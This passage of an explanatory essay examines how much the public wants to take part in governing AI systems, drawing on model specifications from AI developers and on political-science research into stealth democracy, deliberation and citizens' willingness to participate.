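# How much people want to take part in steering AI systems

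## What it means to want a say in AI, and how it is measured

Public participation in AI governance means involving ordinary people in decisions about how artificial intelligence systems behave and where organisations use them. Company staff, public officials and managers currently make most of these decisions. Some developers, academics and campaigners want to include the public through surveys, online consultations or panels of citizens chosen by lot. Nearly all their proposals assume that enough people want to take part. Political scientists have argued for decades over whether enough people want to take part in ordinary government. The question is newer for AI, and it is easy to ask unclearly because "a say in AI" can refer to several kinds of decision and several kinds of wish.

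### What there is to steer

The decisions fall at three levels, and the one closest to the technology is the developer's own rulebook. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from vast amounts of text, and its developer then trains it further to behave as the developer wants. Some developers describe that behaviour in a public document, known as a model specification, and a sentence in one of these documents can affect the answers that millions of people get. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has its Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a constitution. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

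Legislatures, regulators and courts can limit what AI developers sell and decide who pays when a system does harm. Citizens of a democracy already have some say in these decisions through their votes. The law may have less power, however, over what a model specification contains, at least in the United States. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, treats these documents as the point of greatest leverage over a model's values, but warns that regulating their contents raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. An American who dislikes a rule in a model specification may therefore be unable to change it by voting.

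Other decisions about AI are local, such as whether a school allows a tool in the classroom, an employer uses software to sort job applications, or a council allows a data centre. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, argues that people who depend on such institutions deserve a voice in these choices. Daly's clearest example is the data centre, because it draws on resources that a whole community shares. According to International Energy Agency figures that Daly cites, data centres' electricity demand grew by 17 percent in 2025, compared with 3 percent for electricity demand overall. A resident could care a great deal about a local data centre and not at all about a chatbot's default settings. Researchers use the word salience for how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same at all three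 levels.

### Who writes a model specification today

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company writes and revises the Model Spec. Any employee can comment on the text or propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and occasional organised consultations, and OpenAI credits them with many changes.

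The rules are divided into hard rules and defaults. Users and outside developers cannot override the hard rules, most of which forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic or physical harm or break the law. Defaults are starting points that people can change. Some, such as tone, change with the context of a conversation, while others, including objectivity, change only with an explicit instruction.

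On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The reorganisation did not change who holds authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within what is left. OpenAI's staff still decide what goes in the Spec, but Constantin reports that the company is also asking members of the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

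The new text also limits what the model may decide. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what a person "really" wants or what a future society should choose. Those choices are left to people, though it is people at OpenAI who decide the wording of the Spec.

Anthropic's arrangement is similar in this respect. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists a handful of staff and several Claude models as authors, and acknowledges outside reviewers. Where Anthropic, its business customers and its users disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say, subject to outside constraints such as government regulation. However, the company has held talks with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural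 groups, and *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic) describes these talks as a possible influence on the constitution. Anthropic also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI (*2026 Public Benefit Report*, 2026).

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI without political accountability. Austin writes as a campaigner, but the companies' own accounts of their model specifications support the point about who decides.

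Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as a text about character and virtue. This difference matters for anyone who hopes to consult the public on them, because it is much easier to ask a thousand people whether a chatbot should volunteer its political opinions than to ask them what good judgement consists of.

### Four things a person may want

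A process preference is a preference about how a decision is made and who makes it, rather than about what is decided. People can have strong process preferences on subjects where they have almost no view of the right answer. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse write in *Stealth Democracy*, a study of Americans' attitudes to government, that "many people have vague policy preferences and crystal-clear process preferences".

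Somebody who calls for more public control over AI may have any of these wishes:

- A good outcome. She wants the rule to be a sensible one, whoever writes it.
- The right to object. If the rule turns out badly, she wants to be able to complain and have someone reconsider it.
- A say. She wants to be able to influence the decision, whether or not she spends time on it. Her influence may run through a representative, or through a vote she can use when she cares to.
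- Taking part. She wants to spend her own time on the decision by answering, discussing, voting or serving on a panel.

A week before a local referendum, a nurse asks a chatbot whether rent control works. The chatbot could refuse, set out both sides, report what most economists think, or recommend a vote. Someone has to choose a default for contested political questions like this, and OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen much the same one. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model approaches the question objectively unless the user explicitly asks it to take a perspective. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give balanced information, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and generally not volunteer political opinions. A business that builds a product on Claude can change this default within limits.

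The nurse may well want that default to be fair. She may want somewhere to report a slanted answer, and a reply when she does. She may also think it wrong that a company in San Francisco decides this alone, and want the views of people like her to count, perhaps through her elected representatives or a properly drawn sample of the public. None of this means she would give up a Saturday to discuss the rule. She works shifts, and the rule rarely affects her. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a one-week sample, about 5.75 percent of American conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01 percent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

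The nurse's position is coherent and may be common. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse report that people want to know they could step in, even when they don't currently intend to. But if the nurse is to have a say without spending time on it, somebody else must take part on her behalf. The number of willing people a scheme needs depends on its design. A panel of forty needs forty, while an open consultation presented as representing a whole country needs far more, from every part of it.

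A person can have a lot of control over their own chatbot and still have no say in how it behaves for everyone else. The nurse can tell it to argue for rent control, and it will, but the next user still gets the default. Daly similarly distinguishes freedom from influence, recalling being free to choose which stories to read online without knowing why those stories had appeared.

### What taking part costs

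Whether people want to take part depends on what it requires of them, which is mainly time. The durations below are rough, and organisers vary them.

| Way of taking part | Time | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Poll question | About a minute | Picks from answers that a pollster wrote |
| Feedback form | A few minutes | Reports a bad answer or a disliked rule |
| Long survey or online voting on statements | Ten minutes to an hour | Judges many proposals, sometimes adds one |
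| Written comment on a draft | An hour or more | Reads the text and argues for changes |
| Public meeting | An evening | Listens, questions, perhaps speaks |
| Workshop | A day or a weekend | Learns about an issue and discusses it with strangers |
| Citizens' assembly | Several weekends | Hears experts, discusses, makes recommendations or decisions |

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen at random, who go through all of the steps in the bottom row. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, describes a US assembly on high-risk AI. Forty residents of 21 states met by videoconference over eight days and heard testimony from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. They didn't have to travel, but they still had to give up eight days, and Zhang notes that participants need payment and other support.

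Methods that take less of people's time also let them do less. In a one-minute poll, respondents cannot change the question, learn anything new or explain that none of the answers fits. Happily answering such a poll shows that a person is willing to spend a minute, but it is weak evidence that they would spend a weekend taking part.

### Three kinds of evidence

Most of the available evidence comes from general opinion questions, such as whether the public should have more influence over AI or whether the government should regulate it. People often read more into a "yes" than the respondent meant. Austin, for instance, cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place, and takes this as a sign that most people reject the way AI is governed now.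 But these figures measure policy preferences, and someone could want strict regulation written by specialists without wanting to take part in the decisions themselves.

Questions about process can also mislead through the answers they offer. For part of their book, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse placed people's wishes on a scale from decisions made entirely by the people to decisions made entirely by elected officials. The scale had no place for decision-makers who gain nothing from their position. A respondent who distrusted politicians could express this only by moving towards "the people". Hibbing and Theiss-Morse warn that the result gives the inaccurate impression that people want to be more involved.

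Hypothetical invitations, in which the researcher describes an event and asks whether the respondent would go, come closer to measuring whether people want to take part. Respondents can consider the time and effort involved but don't have to commit either, so they typically overstate their willingness. Agreeing sounds public-spirited, and it is easy to overlook obligations such as a night shift when imagining a weekend event. Occasionally, people may understate their willingness because they picture a shouting match and turn down a discussion they would have enjoyed. The level of agreement is therefore less reliable than the difference between two versions of a question. If many more people accept when told that the developer must act on the result, the gap is informative even if both percentages are too high.

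Researchers can also measure interest by the take-up rate, which is the share of people invited to a real process who actually take part. A common mistake is to treat everyone else as unwilling. Some never opened the letter, and others work at weekends, distrust the sender or doubt that they know enough. The rate is also lower when there are more volunteers than places. Suppose an organiser writes to 10,000 households, one person in each of 500 households volunteers, and the panel has 40 seats. The take-up rate is 0.4 percent, but 5 percent of households produced a volunteer. Both figures are correct, but one is more than twelve times the other, so readers need to know whether a figure counts volunteers or participants.

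Participants are also a poor guide to the people who stayed away. By the end, nearly all of Zhang's participants felt able to tell someone what AI is and does. That is good evidence about what ordinary people can learn, but it comes from people who had agreed to take part for eight days.

Opinion questions and hypothetical invitations thus tend to overestimate how much people want to take part. Real invitations tend to underestimate it, though payment can draw in people who mainly want the money. The true level for any given process probably lies somewhere in between.

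### Four views of what citizens want

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that most people would rather not take part in politics and prefer what they call stealth democracy, in which unselfish decision-makers govern out of sight and public input is possible but rarely needed. A rival view is that people stay away because their views are ignored in politics as they know it, and would take part if it made a difference. People with technocratic attitudes want independent experts to decide instead of politicians or the public. Supporters of citizens' assemblies want a few citizens, chosen by lot, to decide for the rest. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes such an assembly, independent of the leading AI companies and of national governments, to control how fast the most advanced systems develop.

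## The view that most people would rather not take part

In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the University of Nebraska-Lincoln political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that most Americans would rather not take part in political decisions, or even know the details of how they are made. They say that many American politicians, commentators and scholars had this backward in believing that Americans distrust any decision-maker who isn't close to ordinary people, would prefer to rule themselves, and support any reform that takes power from elites.

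The name refers to stealth aircraft such as the B-2 bomber, which everyone knows about but radar rarely detects. People likewise want democratic procedures to be there if they need them but otherwise out of sight.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse claim that people dislike politics itself, meaning the process of openly reaching a decision when people disagree. They claim people would dislike it even in the best of circumstances, not that people lack the ability to take part. On this view, easier voter registration or a better-behaved Congress would not produce a large and lasting rise in participation. If they are right, a better-designed process for the public to help steer AI will not make many more people willing to take part.

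### What Americans told the researchers

The evidence comes from focus groups that the two researchers held around the United States in 1997 and a national survey in 1998. *The Perils of Voice and the Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse, 2002) quotes several participants. Carol had gone to a city council meeting because a class required it, and had not gone since: "Wheel of Fortune is on. I'm comfortable. It's cold out." John said that people who claim to have no time still find time to watch the hospital drama *ER*. Gary talked about the eight hours a day it takes to pay the bills. Mike said he thought his opinion counted, but he had skipped some elections because he had other things to do that day.

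Mike's remark matters because a common explanation for low participation is that people feel ignored. But Theiss-Morse doesn't report how many other participants felt as he did. Muhlberger (2018), in *Stealth Democracy: Authoritarianism and Democratic Deliberation*, objects that the two researchers interpreted the focus groups without rigorously analyzing what participants said.

The survey provides firmer numbers. Respondents said whether they agreed with statements about how government should work, including these four:

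| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Elected officials would do more for the country "if they would stop talking and just take action on important problems" | 86% |
| "What people call compromise is really just selling out on one's principles" | 60% |
| "Our government would run better if decisions were left up to successful business people" | Nearly a third |
| Government would run better with decisions left to "non-elected, independent experts rather than politicians or the people" | About a third |

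Nearly half of respondents agreed with at least one of the last two statements. Theiss-Morse considers this the telling result, because business people and unelected experts would not have to answer to the public. If Americans wanted more power for themselves, she argues, they would have rejected both ideas outright.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also found that 93.5 percent of respondents agreed with at least one of three statements, covering debate, compromise and government by elites, and that 76 percent agreed with two or more. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the 86 percent who wanted officials to stop talking account for nearly all of it, and a person can be tired of political speeches without wanting experts to govern.

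### Why people would want this

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse trace the preference to what psychologists call false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinions. In the 1998 survey, 80 percent of respondents believed that Americans widely agreed on the most important problem facing the country. Yet only 6.5 percent named crime, the most common answer.

The gap may exaggerate how much people disagreed. If respondents used their own words, one who answered "crime" and another who answered "drugs" would count as disagreeing, even if they had the same problem in mind. Still, 80 percent is far from any plausible measure of agreement. Theiss-Morse suspects that people make the same mistake about interest in politics, so those who care about few issues assume that hardly anyone else cares either.

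Nearly all Americans want less crime and better schools, but many do not realise how sharply they would disagree about how to get them. Because they assume that everyone wants the same things, they conclude that special interests must be responsible when politicians keep arguing. They come to see debate as pointless and compromise as corrupt, and they think governing is a matter of having somebody competent carry out goals that everyone already shares.

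Elected officials are the obvious people to make decisions for the public, but Americans believe that these officials look after themselves. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think that people mind this more than they mind losing on any particular policy. They compare citizens to children who care less about winning a privilege than about stopping a sibling from getting it. Because voters are one of the few checks on selfish politicians, people support referendums and other reforms that would give voters more power. They would happily do without the extra power if politicians were unselfish. As Hibbing and Theiss-Morse put it, "they want responsiveness and accountability to be unnecessary".

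Webb (2012), in *Who is willing to participate, and how?*, explains the difference using two terms from research on how legislatures supervise government agencies. Police-patrol oversight is constant, whereas fire-alarm oversight begins only when somebody reports a problem. The citizens Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe want fire-alarm oversight. The nurse who wants somewhere to report a slanted answer is asking an AI company for much the same thing.

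Some people reach this position because they can't stand conflict, not because they have a false belief about consensus. People who think political disagreement is fake might change their minds if they learned that it is real, but learning this probably wouldn't stop others from hating arguments.

As further evidence, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse point to the months after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Nine in ten Americans approved of President Bush's performance, three in four approved of Congress, and trust in government reached its highest level in forty years. The government had not become more accountable, and power had even moved away from Congress towards the president and the military. On their reading, the difference was that the parties had stopped fighting and politicians seemed to be acting for everyone. However, they concede that patriotism was the main cause of the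 rise, so the episode is consistent with their theory but only a weak test of it.

### When speaking up makes things worse

Theiss-Morse doubts that wider participation brings any of the benefits its supporters usually expect: better decisions, better citizens and a political system that people regard as more legitimate. If it did, even reluctant citizens might be glad they were persuaded to take part.

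Part of Theiss-Morse's evidence comes from New England town meetings, where residents decide local matters in person. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge observed these meetings in a town she called Selby and interviewed many residents. A farmer told her that he felt inferior to the people who dared to speak, and that many neighbours who never came felt the same. Mansbridge concluded that face-to-face debate further disadvantaged those who already had the least power. Theiss-Morse adds that women, minorities and less educated people are the most likely to leave such meetings feeling humiliated or powerless.

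A British experiment found no such harm. In *Deliberative Versus Parliamentary Democracy in the UK*, Webb, Bale and Taggart compared people who distrusted politicians but were interested in politics with people who were neither trusting nor interested. The uninterested group did not obviously enjoy a political discussion less, or lose confidence because of it. The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that a well-run discussion may avoid the harm found in Selby's town meetings.

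The argument about legitimacy applies more directly to AI companies. The psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues studied people who had appeared before an Illinois traffic and misdemeanour court. Those who believed they'd had a chance to make their case were more willing to accept the judge's decision, even when it went against them. Many advocates of participation infer that giving people a voice makes them accept decisions in general.

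Theiss-Morse replies that a judge has nothing to gain from the verdict. She asks the reader to imagine Jane, who can make a decision that benefits herself at the reader's expense. If Jane decides without asking, her only excuse is that she may not have known what the reader wanted. She loses that excuse if she listens to the reader's impassioned plea and then decides in her own favor anyway.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse tested this in an experiment they presented at a political science conference in 2002. Some participants could tell a self-interested decision-maker what they wanted, and others could not. Those who had spoken were much more upset afterwards about both the outcome and how the decision-maker had reached it. Theiss-Morse's account does not include the number of participants, the size of the difference or what was at stake, so the result is a reason to take the risk seriously but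 can't show how large it is.

Related experiments support her assumption about selfish decision-makers. They build on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. Earlier researchers had found that people were happy to receive $3 from a player who kept $3, but unhappy if the player kept $13. *Accepting Authoritative Decisions* (Hibbing and Alford, 2004) kept the participant's payoff the same and changed how it came about. Participants reacted much worse to a small payoff when a decision-maker had deliberately kept the larger share than when chance or merit had produced the same result. They also reacted worse to decision-makers who had wanted the job than to reluctant ones. These findings show that people care about decision-makers' motives, but not that a chance to speak makes people react worse.

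An AI company that consults its users may find itself in Jane's position. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask the public for its views, but they earn money from their models and make the final decision themselves. Suppose a user complains at length that a chatbot ends every answer with a question that draws her into another half hour of conversation. The company benefits when people stay longer, and it leaves the behaviour unchanged. She can no longer assume that the company had overlooked the problem, and she may trust it less than a user it never asked would.

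Many of the rules in a model specification do not create this kind of conflict between the company and its users. A developer gains little from favoring one answer about rent control over another, so users may see it as more like a judge. Users' effort probably matters too, since a person who answered a one-minute poll has less reason to feel snubbed than one who spent an evening writing. The risk is greatest when a company asks for serious effort on a question that affects its profits.

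### Finland and Britain

*What Kind of Democracy Do the People Want?* (Rapeli and Strandberg, 2024) compares Finnish voters' responses to the statement about independent experts in four election surveys. Agreement was 35 percent in 2007, 17 percent in 2011, 36 percent in 2015 and 40 percent in 2019. In every year except 2011, the Finnish figure was close to or above the American one. But even in 2019, only 11 percent agreed fully.

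Leaving decisions to experts instead of citizens, which 40 percent of Finns favoured, also had less support than the alternatives. In the 2019 survey, 61 percent wanted referendums to decide important questions more often, and 77 percent wanted organised discussions for ordinary citizens to support representative democracy. Since 77 and 40 percent add up to 117, at least about a sixth of respondents must have favoured both the discussions and leaving decisions to experts.

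Rapeli and Strandberg also found that people with little interest in politics were more likely to favour the experts, as Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would expect. The feeling that the political system does not respond to citizens was a stronger predictor, but it is harder to interpret. People who feel this way may turn to experts because they think politicians are selfish, but they could equally want to be heard and have given up hope.

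Webb surveyed a representative sample of Britons in 2011 and sorted them by their trust in politicians and their interest in politics. About 62 percent had low trust but high interest, and Webb calls them dissatisfied democrats. Another 29 percent had low trust and low interest, and he calls them stealth democrats. He did not use the American statements to define this group, so the 29 percent is not the share of Britons who want stealth democracy. Only 16 percent of them thought that political elites should be left to govern, and more than half wanted voters to have a direct say in making laws.

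Webb's other figures suggest that this does not refute the view. Whether or not they were interested in politics, more than 70 percent of people who trusted politicians were willing to leave elites to govern, compared with fewer than 20 percent of people who distrusted politicians. The trusting groups were small, and the one with low interest had only about a dozen members. Even so, this is the pattern to expect if people will delegate to decision-makers they trust and want a say mainly to restrain those they don't.

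Stoker and Hay (2017), in *Understanding and Challenging Populist Negativity towards Politics*, found that stealth attitudes are also well established in Britain. They interpret these attitudes as populist frustration with politicians rather than a considered preference for a different kind of democracy. The same citizens can also view democratic politics more generously, depending partly on what has just prompted them to think about it. When asked which reforms they would like, people favoured making representatives behave better more than creating new ways to take part, which supports Hibbing and Theiss-Morse on that point at least.

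### What agreement with the statements shows

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and it is particularly easy to agree that politicians should stop talking and act. The statement mentions no drawback. Bengtsson's *Citizens' Perceptions of Political Processes* describes a 2011 Finnish survey that did include one. Respondents placed themselves on a scale between discussing an issue thoroughly before deciding and making decisions rather than discussing. The average was 0.48, where 0 is discussion and 1 is decisions. The Finnish and American surveys were thirteen years apart and covered different populations, but the contrast suggests that much of the 86 percent came from the wording.

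The same Finnish survey asked 806 people about government by experts in three ways, and their support depended on the question. They mostly disagreed with the original statement, in which experts would decide "rather than politicians or the people", and nearly a tenth said they didn't know. They were mildly positive when asked to rate decisions by experts in different fields as a way of governing, with an average of 0.57 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). When they had to choose between independent experts and elected representatives, they leaned clearly towards the representatives.

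Bengtsson found that people who favoured experts on one question tended to favour them on the others, and that answers to the questions about representatives also tended to go together, as did answers to those about citizen involvement. People seem to have preferences about how decisions are made, even if these are vague. Such questions are therefore better for finding out who leans towards experts than for estimating what share of a country wants experts in charge.

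A more basic limitation is that all four American statements are about how officials, business people or experts should behave, and none mentions the respondent's own time. Someone who is tired of hearing politicians argue might still enjoy a weekend of discussing AI with strangers. Bengtsson notes that Neblo and colleagues found Americans far more willing to take part in discussions than sceptics had suggested. The claim that people would rather not take part depends much more on the focus groups than on the survey.

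People may also agree with the statements for reasons Hibbing and Theiss-Morse did not have in mind. Muhlberger proposes authoritarianism, which he defines as the belief that people should defer to authority without good reason. Business leaders and experts are authorities, and public argument weakens authority, so an authoritarian would agree with the statements without wanting to delegate dull decisions and check the results. He tested the idea on 568 Pittsburgh residents and 99 young Canadians who took part in organised discussions, and found that authoritarian attitudes strongly predicted agreement. If he is right, some people who seem content to delegate do not care whether they would be warned if something went wrong.

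### The later version and the authors' remedy

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse have since revised both the theory and the questions. In *Who Do the People Want to Govern?* (2021), they and their colleagues complain that research on process preferences relies largely on four survey items that are "not up to the task". Their own stealth democracy index has four items, so they are apparently criticising it. They developed more than 50 new items for use in different countries.

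In the new theory, people still want elites to make the important decisions, but only once those elites deeply understand the problems ordinary people face. Empathy was part of the theory from the start, but in 2002 the main demand was that decision-makers should not profit from their position. An unselfish expert who knew nothing about the lives of shift workers might have been acceptable. The new theory requires experts to learn about those lives, so the public has to contribute something, though it could be as little as an interview.

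Theiss-Morse writes that she would love to see more people participate, and she does not want to give people the stealth democracy they prefer. She considers accepting that government will be unpopular, but sees drawbacks. In 1998, for example, congressional leaders avoided difficult issues for fear of losing public approval. She also considers making politics less profitable for politicians. She writes that Americans would gladly pay them the minimum wage, but that removing the influence of special interests is virtually impossible without violating the Constitution.

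Theiss-Morse recommends civic education. Schools teach constitutional facts and encourage volunteering, but they tend to avoid controversy, so students are unprepared for real political conflict. She wants them to learn how widely Americans' concerns differ, and to take part in simulations where they must reach agreement despite divided opinions. In *Stealth Democracy*, she and Hibbing similarly argue that participation can do good when participants understand that society is diverse and that making democratic decisions is frustrating.

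This remedy is hard to reconcile with their claim that the aversion to politics is deep. If lessons can reduce it, then at least part of it comes from a mistaken belief that people can correct. Muhlberger's results also suggest this, since agreement with the stealth democracy statements fell among people who took part in his discussions. However, all of them had been willing to attend, so the results may not apply to people like Carol, who would have stayed home.

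## The view that people would take part if it made a difference

Another possible reason people stay away from public meetings is that politics seems rigged. Supporters of deliberative democracy, the theory that political decisions should rest on reasoned public discussion, tend to hold this view. They think much of what looks like apathy is frustration, and that people would return if officials were honest and listened to them. In *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*, Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) tested this view against the stealth democracy view in three studies of Americans. They also cite an earlier finding that 85 percent of people who had not attended a meeting on public issues said nobody had ever invited them.

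Both views treat the wish to take part as a conditional preference, one that depends on something else. For example, a voter who likes divided government might choose a senator based on the president's party. Here the preference depends on how corrupt politics is, and the two views predict opposite responses. In a passage that Neblo and colleagues quote, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse compare political involvement to medicine that people take to keep greedy politicians under control. On this view, participation should fall if politicians behave better. On the rival view, corruption keeps people away, so participation should rise if politicians behave better.

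Suppose new owners take over the company behind the nurse's chatbot, and she believes they care more about users than about profit. If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right about her, she will stop worrying about the chatbot's rules and ignore the company's next consultation. If the rival view is right, she is more likely to respond, because she now expects somebody to read what she writes. Both kinds of people probably exist, so the dispute is about how common each is.

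### If politics were less corrupt

In September 2008, Neblo and colleagues asked 404 members of an American survey panel whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved in politics if self-serving officials and powerful special interests had less influence over it. They then asked the same question about officials and interests of this kind having more influence.

| Response to the two questions | Share |
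|---|---|
| More interested if politics were less corrupt, and less interested if it were more corrupt | 62% |
| Less interested if politics were less corrupt, and more interested if it were more corrupt (the stealth pattern) | 8% |
| The same answer to both | 30% |

For every person who fitted the stealth view, nearly eight fitted the rival view. When the researchers asked about sessions where citizens discuss important issues with their member of Congress, the ratio was more than eleven to one.

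A gap this wide is hard to dismiss, but the 62 percent is probably too high. Respondents saw both questions on one screen, and the researchers did not randomise the order. Someone who had just said that less corruption would make her more interested would probably say that more corruption would make her less interested, if only to be consistent. The answers ran from "definitely more interested" to "definitely less interested", with no option for people whose interest would stay the same. Those people had to give the same answer twice or make up a change, and many may have picked whichever change sounded sensible.

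The questions were also about corruption, which is only part of what might keep people away. A person could find honest politics more pleasant and still think her own opinion would change nothing.

### If somebody invited them

For their hypothetical invitation, Neblo and colleagues used a 2006 online survey of more than 3,000 people. They described a session for citizens and varied five features at random:

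- It lasted an hour or a day.
- People met in person or online.
- They discussed important issues in general, or immigration in particular.
- They talked among themselves, with local officials or with their member of Congress.
- They received $25, or the description did not mention money.

Eighty-three percent of respondents were at least somewhat interested. This includes 29 percent who were only "somewhat interested", which can be a polite way of saying no, so the 54 percent who were "quite" or "extremely" interested are a safer measure of real interest.

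Having a member of Congress present raised interest by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and the $25 raised it by 0.12. Having local officials present had no effect, so people seem to have cared whether the person listening had real power. This fits the view that people want to make a difference, although the effect is small. The topic had no significant effect either, even though only 10 percent of respondents named immigration as the country's most important problem. People may therefore be willing to discuss subjects they don't consider most important.

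More surprisingly, respondents were about as interested in a session lasting a whole day as in one lasting an hour. Neblo and colleagues suggest that some people may not have thought about the practical demands of attending. If so, they were rating the idea of a session without considering whether they could go.

Webb asked Britons a similar question in 2011, about a session with local MPs or councillors. He randomly divided his sample into four groups of 305 to 365 people. The table shows the share of each group who were very or quite interested.

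| | With £30 | Without payment |
|---|---|---|
| One-day session, presumably in person | 67% | 45% |
| One-hour session online | 65% | 52% |

Payment mattered much more than length. Without payment, the shorter session was seven points more popular, a gap that chance could just about explain in groups of this size. The legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Neblo and colleagues quote, objected to a proposal for a paid national day of discussion, arguing that voters wouldn't need to be paid if the day were worthwhile. The British figures partly support him, but nearly half of the people who heard nothing about money were still interested in giving up a day.

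In the American study, younger, poorer and non-white respondents were keener to take part than others, although these groups are usually less active in politics. Voting within the sample followed the usual pattern, so the sample was not unusual. Education made no significant difference. Neblo and colleagues conclude that sessions like these appeal most to people put off by party politics. But people interested in politics were also much keener than those who were not, so the invitation seems to have appealed to people who follow politics but get little from parties and campaigns.

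The British results are only partly similar. Younger people were again keener to take part, but people in lower occupational classes were less willing than others. It would be risky to assume that poorer people would accept an invitation to discuss AI rules just because it looked different from ordinary politics.

Neblo and colleagues also asked the 17 percent of Americans who were not interested to give their reasons. They could choose more than one.

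| Reason for not wanting to take part | Share of those not interested |
|---|---|
| Do not know enough | 42% |
| Too busy | 31% |
| Dislike conflict | 29% |
| It will not lead to a binding decision | 26% |
| Impossible to discuss politics rationally | 17% |
| Political views are private | 15% |
| No interest in politics | 15% |
| Everyone already knows what to do | 4% |

The last row fits poorly with Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's view that people find debate pointless because they assume everyone agrees. But the table doesn't strongly support the rival view either. The 26 percent who objected that the session would not be binding are only about 4 percent of the whole sample. More people held back because they doubted their own knowledge, and that doubt could well be more common on a technical subject such as AI.

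### When the invitation was real

In the summer and early autumn of 2006, Neblo and colleagues invited survey panel members in 13 congressional districts to discuss immigration online with their own member of Congress. Sixty-five percent agreed in principle. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a session, and 34 percent of those assigned attended. At that rate, about 22 percent of respondents would have attended if everyone who agreed had been assigned a session.

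This figure is impressive, given that participants had to read background material, complete four surveys and be online for an hour at a fixed time. But it covers only people who had already joined a survey panel and answered that survey, and they are probably more willing than most to do what researchers ask. If, for illustration, only one in five people approached by a panel company joined and stayed, and none of the rest would have attended, the rate among everyone approached would be about 4 percent. Some of the people who refuse to join panels would surely talk to their representative, so the true rate would be somewhere between 4 percent and the reported figure.

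An hour online is also much easier than a weekend in a hotel, as Neblo and colleagues acknowledge, so their result is weak evidence of who would join a citizens' assembly.

Neblo and colleagues don't think the drop from 65 percent to 22 percent means that most people who said yes were just being polite. Among those who had agreed, they found few differences between people who attended and people who didn't, as one would expect if most absentees were busy at that hour. Those who attended also differed from those who had refused in much the same ways as the larger group who had agreed. Employed people were less likely to agree, probably because of the fixed time. The nurse might miss such a session because of her shifts, however much she wanted to attend.

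The researchers also found that people who trusted the government were more willing to attend, whereas on the stealth view they should be happy to leave it alone. This can be reconciled with Webb's finding that Britons who trust politicians are willing to let elites govern, because a person can leave the decision to her representative and still want to tell him what she thinks. In Webb's sample, the small group who both trusted politicians and followed politics had the highest turnout at the 2010 election, at 85 percent.

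In the hypothetical study, the prospect of meeting a member of Congress did not raise the interest of people who agreed with the stealth democracy statements as it did other people's. But when their own representative actually invited them, they were more likely than others to accept. Neblo and colleagues argue that the invitation changed their minds about that politician, since someone who sets a date to hear from constituents may be one of the few who care. In similar sessions with an independent immigration expert instead of a politician, agreeing with the statements made no difference to people's willingness to take part.

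That comparison rests on only two sessions with the expert, so it is suggestive at best. Some people may also have accepted because they wanted to express anger to a politician. Neblo and colleagues reply that this would not explain why the hypothetical meeting failed to attract them, but an angry constituent might well find a real meeting more appealing than a hypothetical one.

Of the participants, 95 percent agreed that such sessions were very valuable to democracy, and 96 percent said they would be interested in doing another on a different issue. They had chosen to attend, so their enthusiasm was to be expected. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, by Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, provides a better comparison from a 2017 experiment. Constituents of two US senators were randomly assigned to discuss immigration in an online group, work through the same material alone, or simply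 receive it. Among the 402 people whose answers were analysed, group discussion improved attitudes to the session by 10 percentage points compared with just receiving the material, and working alone improved them by 4 points.

The senators did not join the discussions but received a report on the results, as participants knew they would. People can evidently find a discussion worthwhile without a decision-maker present. Because the group sessions took place at fixed times, some people who disliked the idea may have dropped out beforehand. Minozzi and colleagues adjusted for measured differences between the groups but could not adjust for unmeasured reluctance.

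### What people would settle for

If so many Americans are willing to take part, it is puzzling that so many also agree with the stealth democracy statements. To investigate, Neblo and colleagues wrote a reversed version of each statement, and called these the "sunshine" items. They also let respondents answer "neither agree nor disagree", an option Hibbing and Theiss-Morse had not offered.

| Sunshine item, paraphrased | Agreed | Agreed with the stealth original |
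|---|---|---|
| Officials should debate thoroughly before making major policy changes | 92% | 66% |
| A diverse country needs openness to other views and willingness to compromise | 83% | 43% |
| Running a government differs in important ways from managing a business | 73% | 18% |
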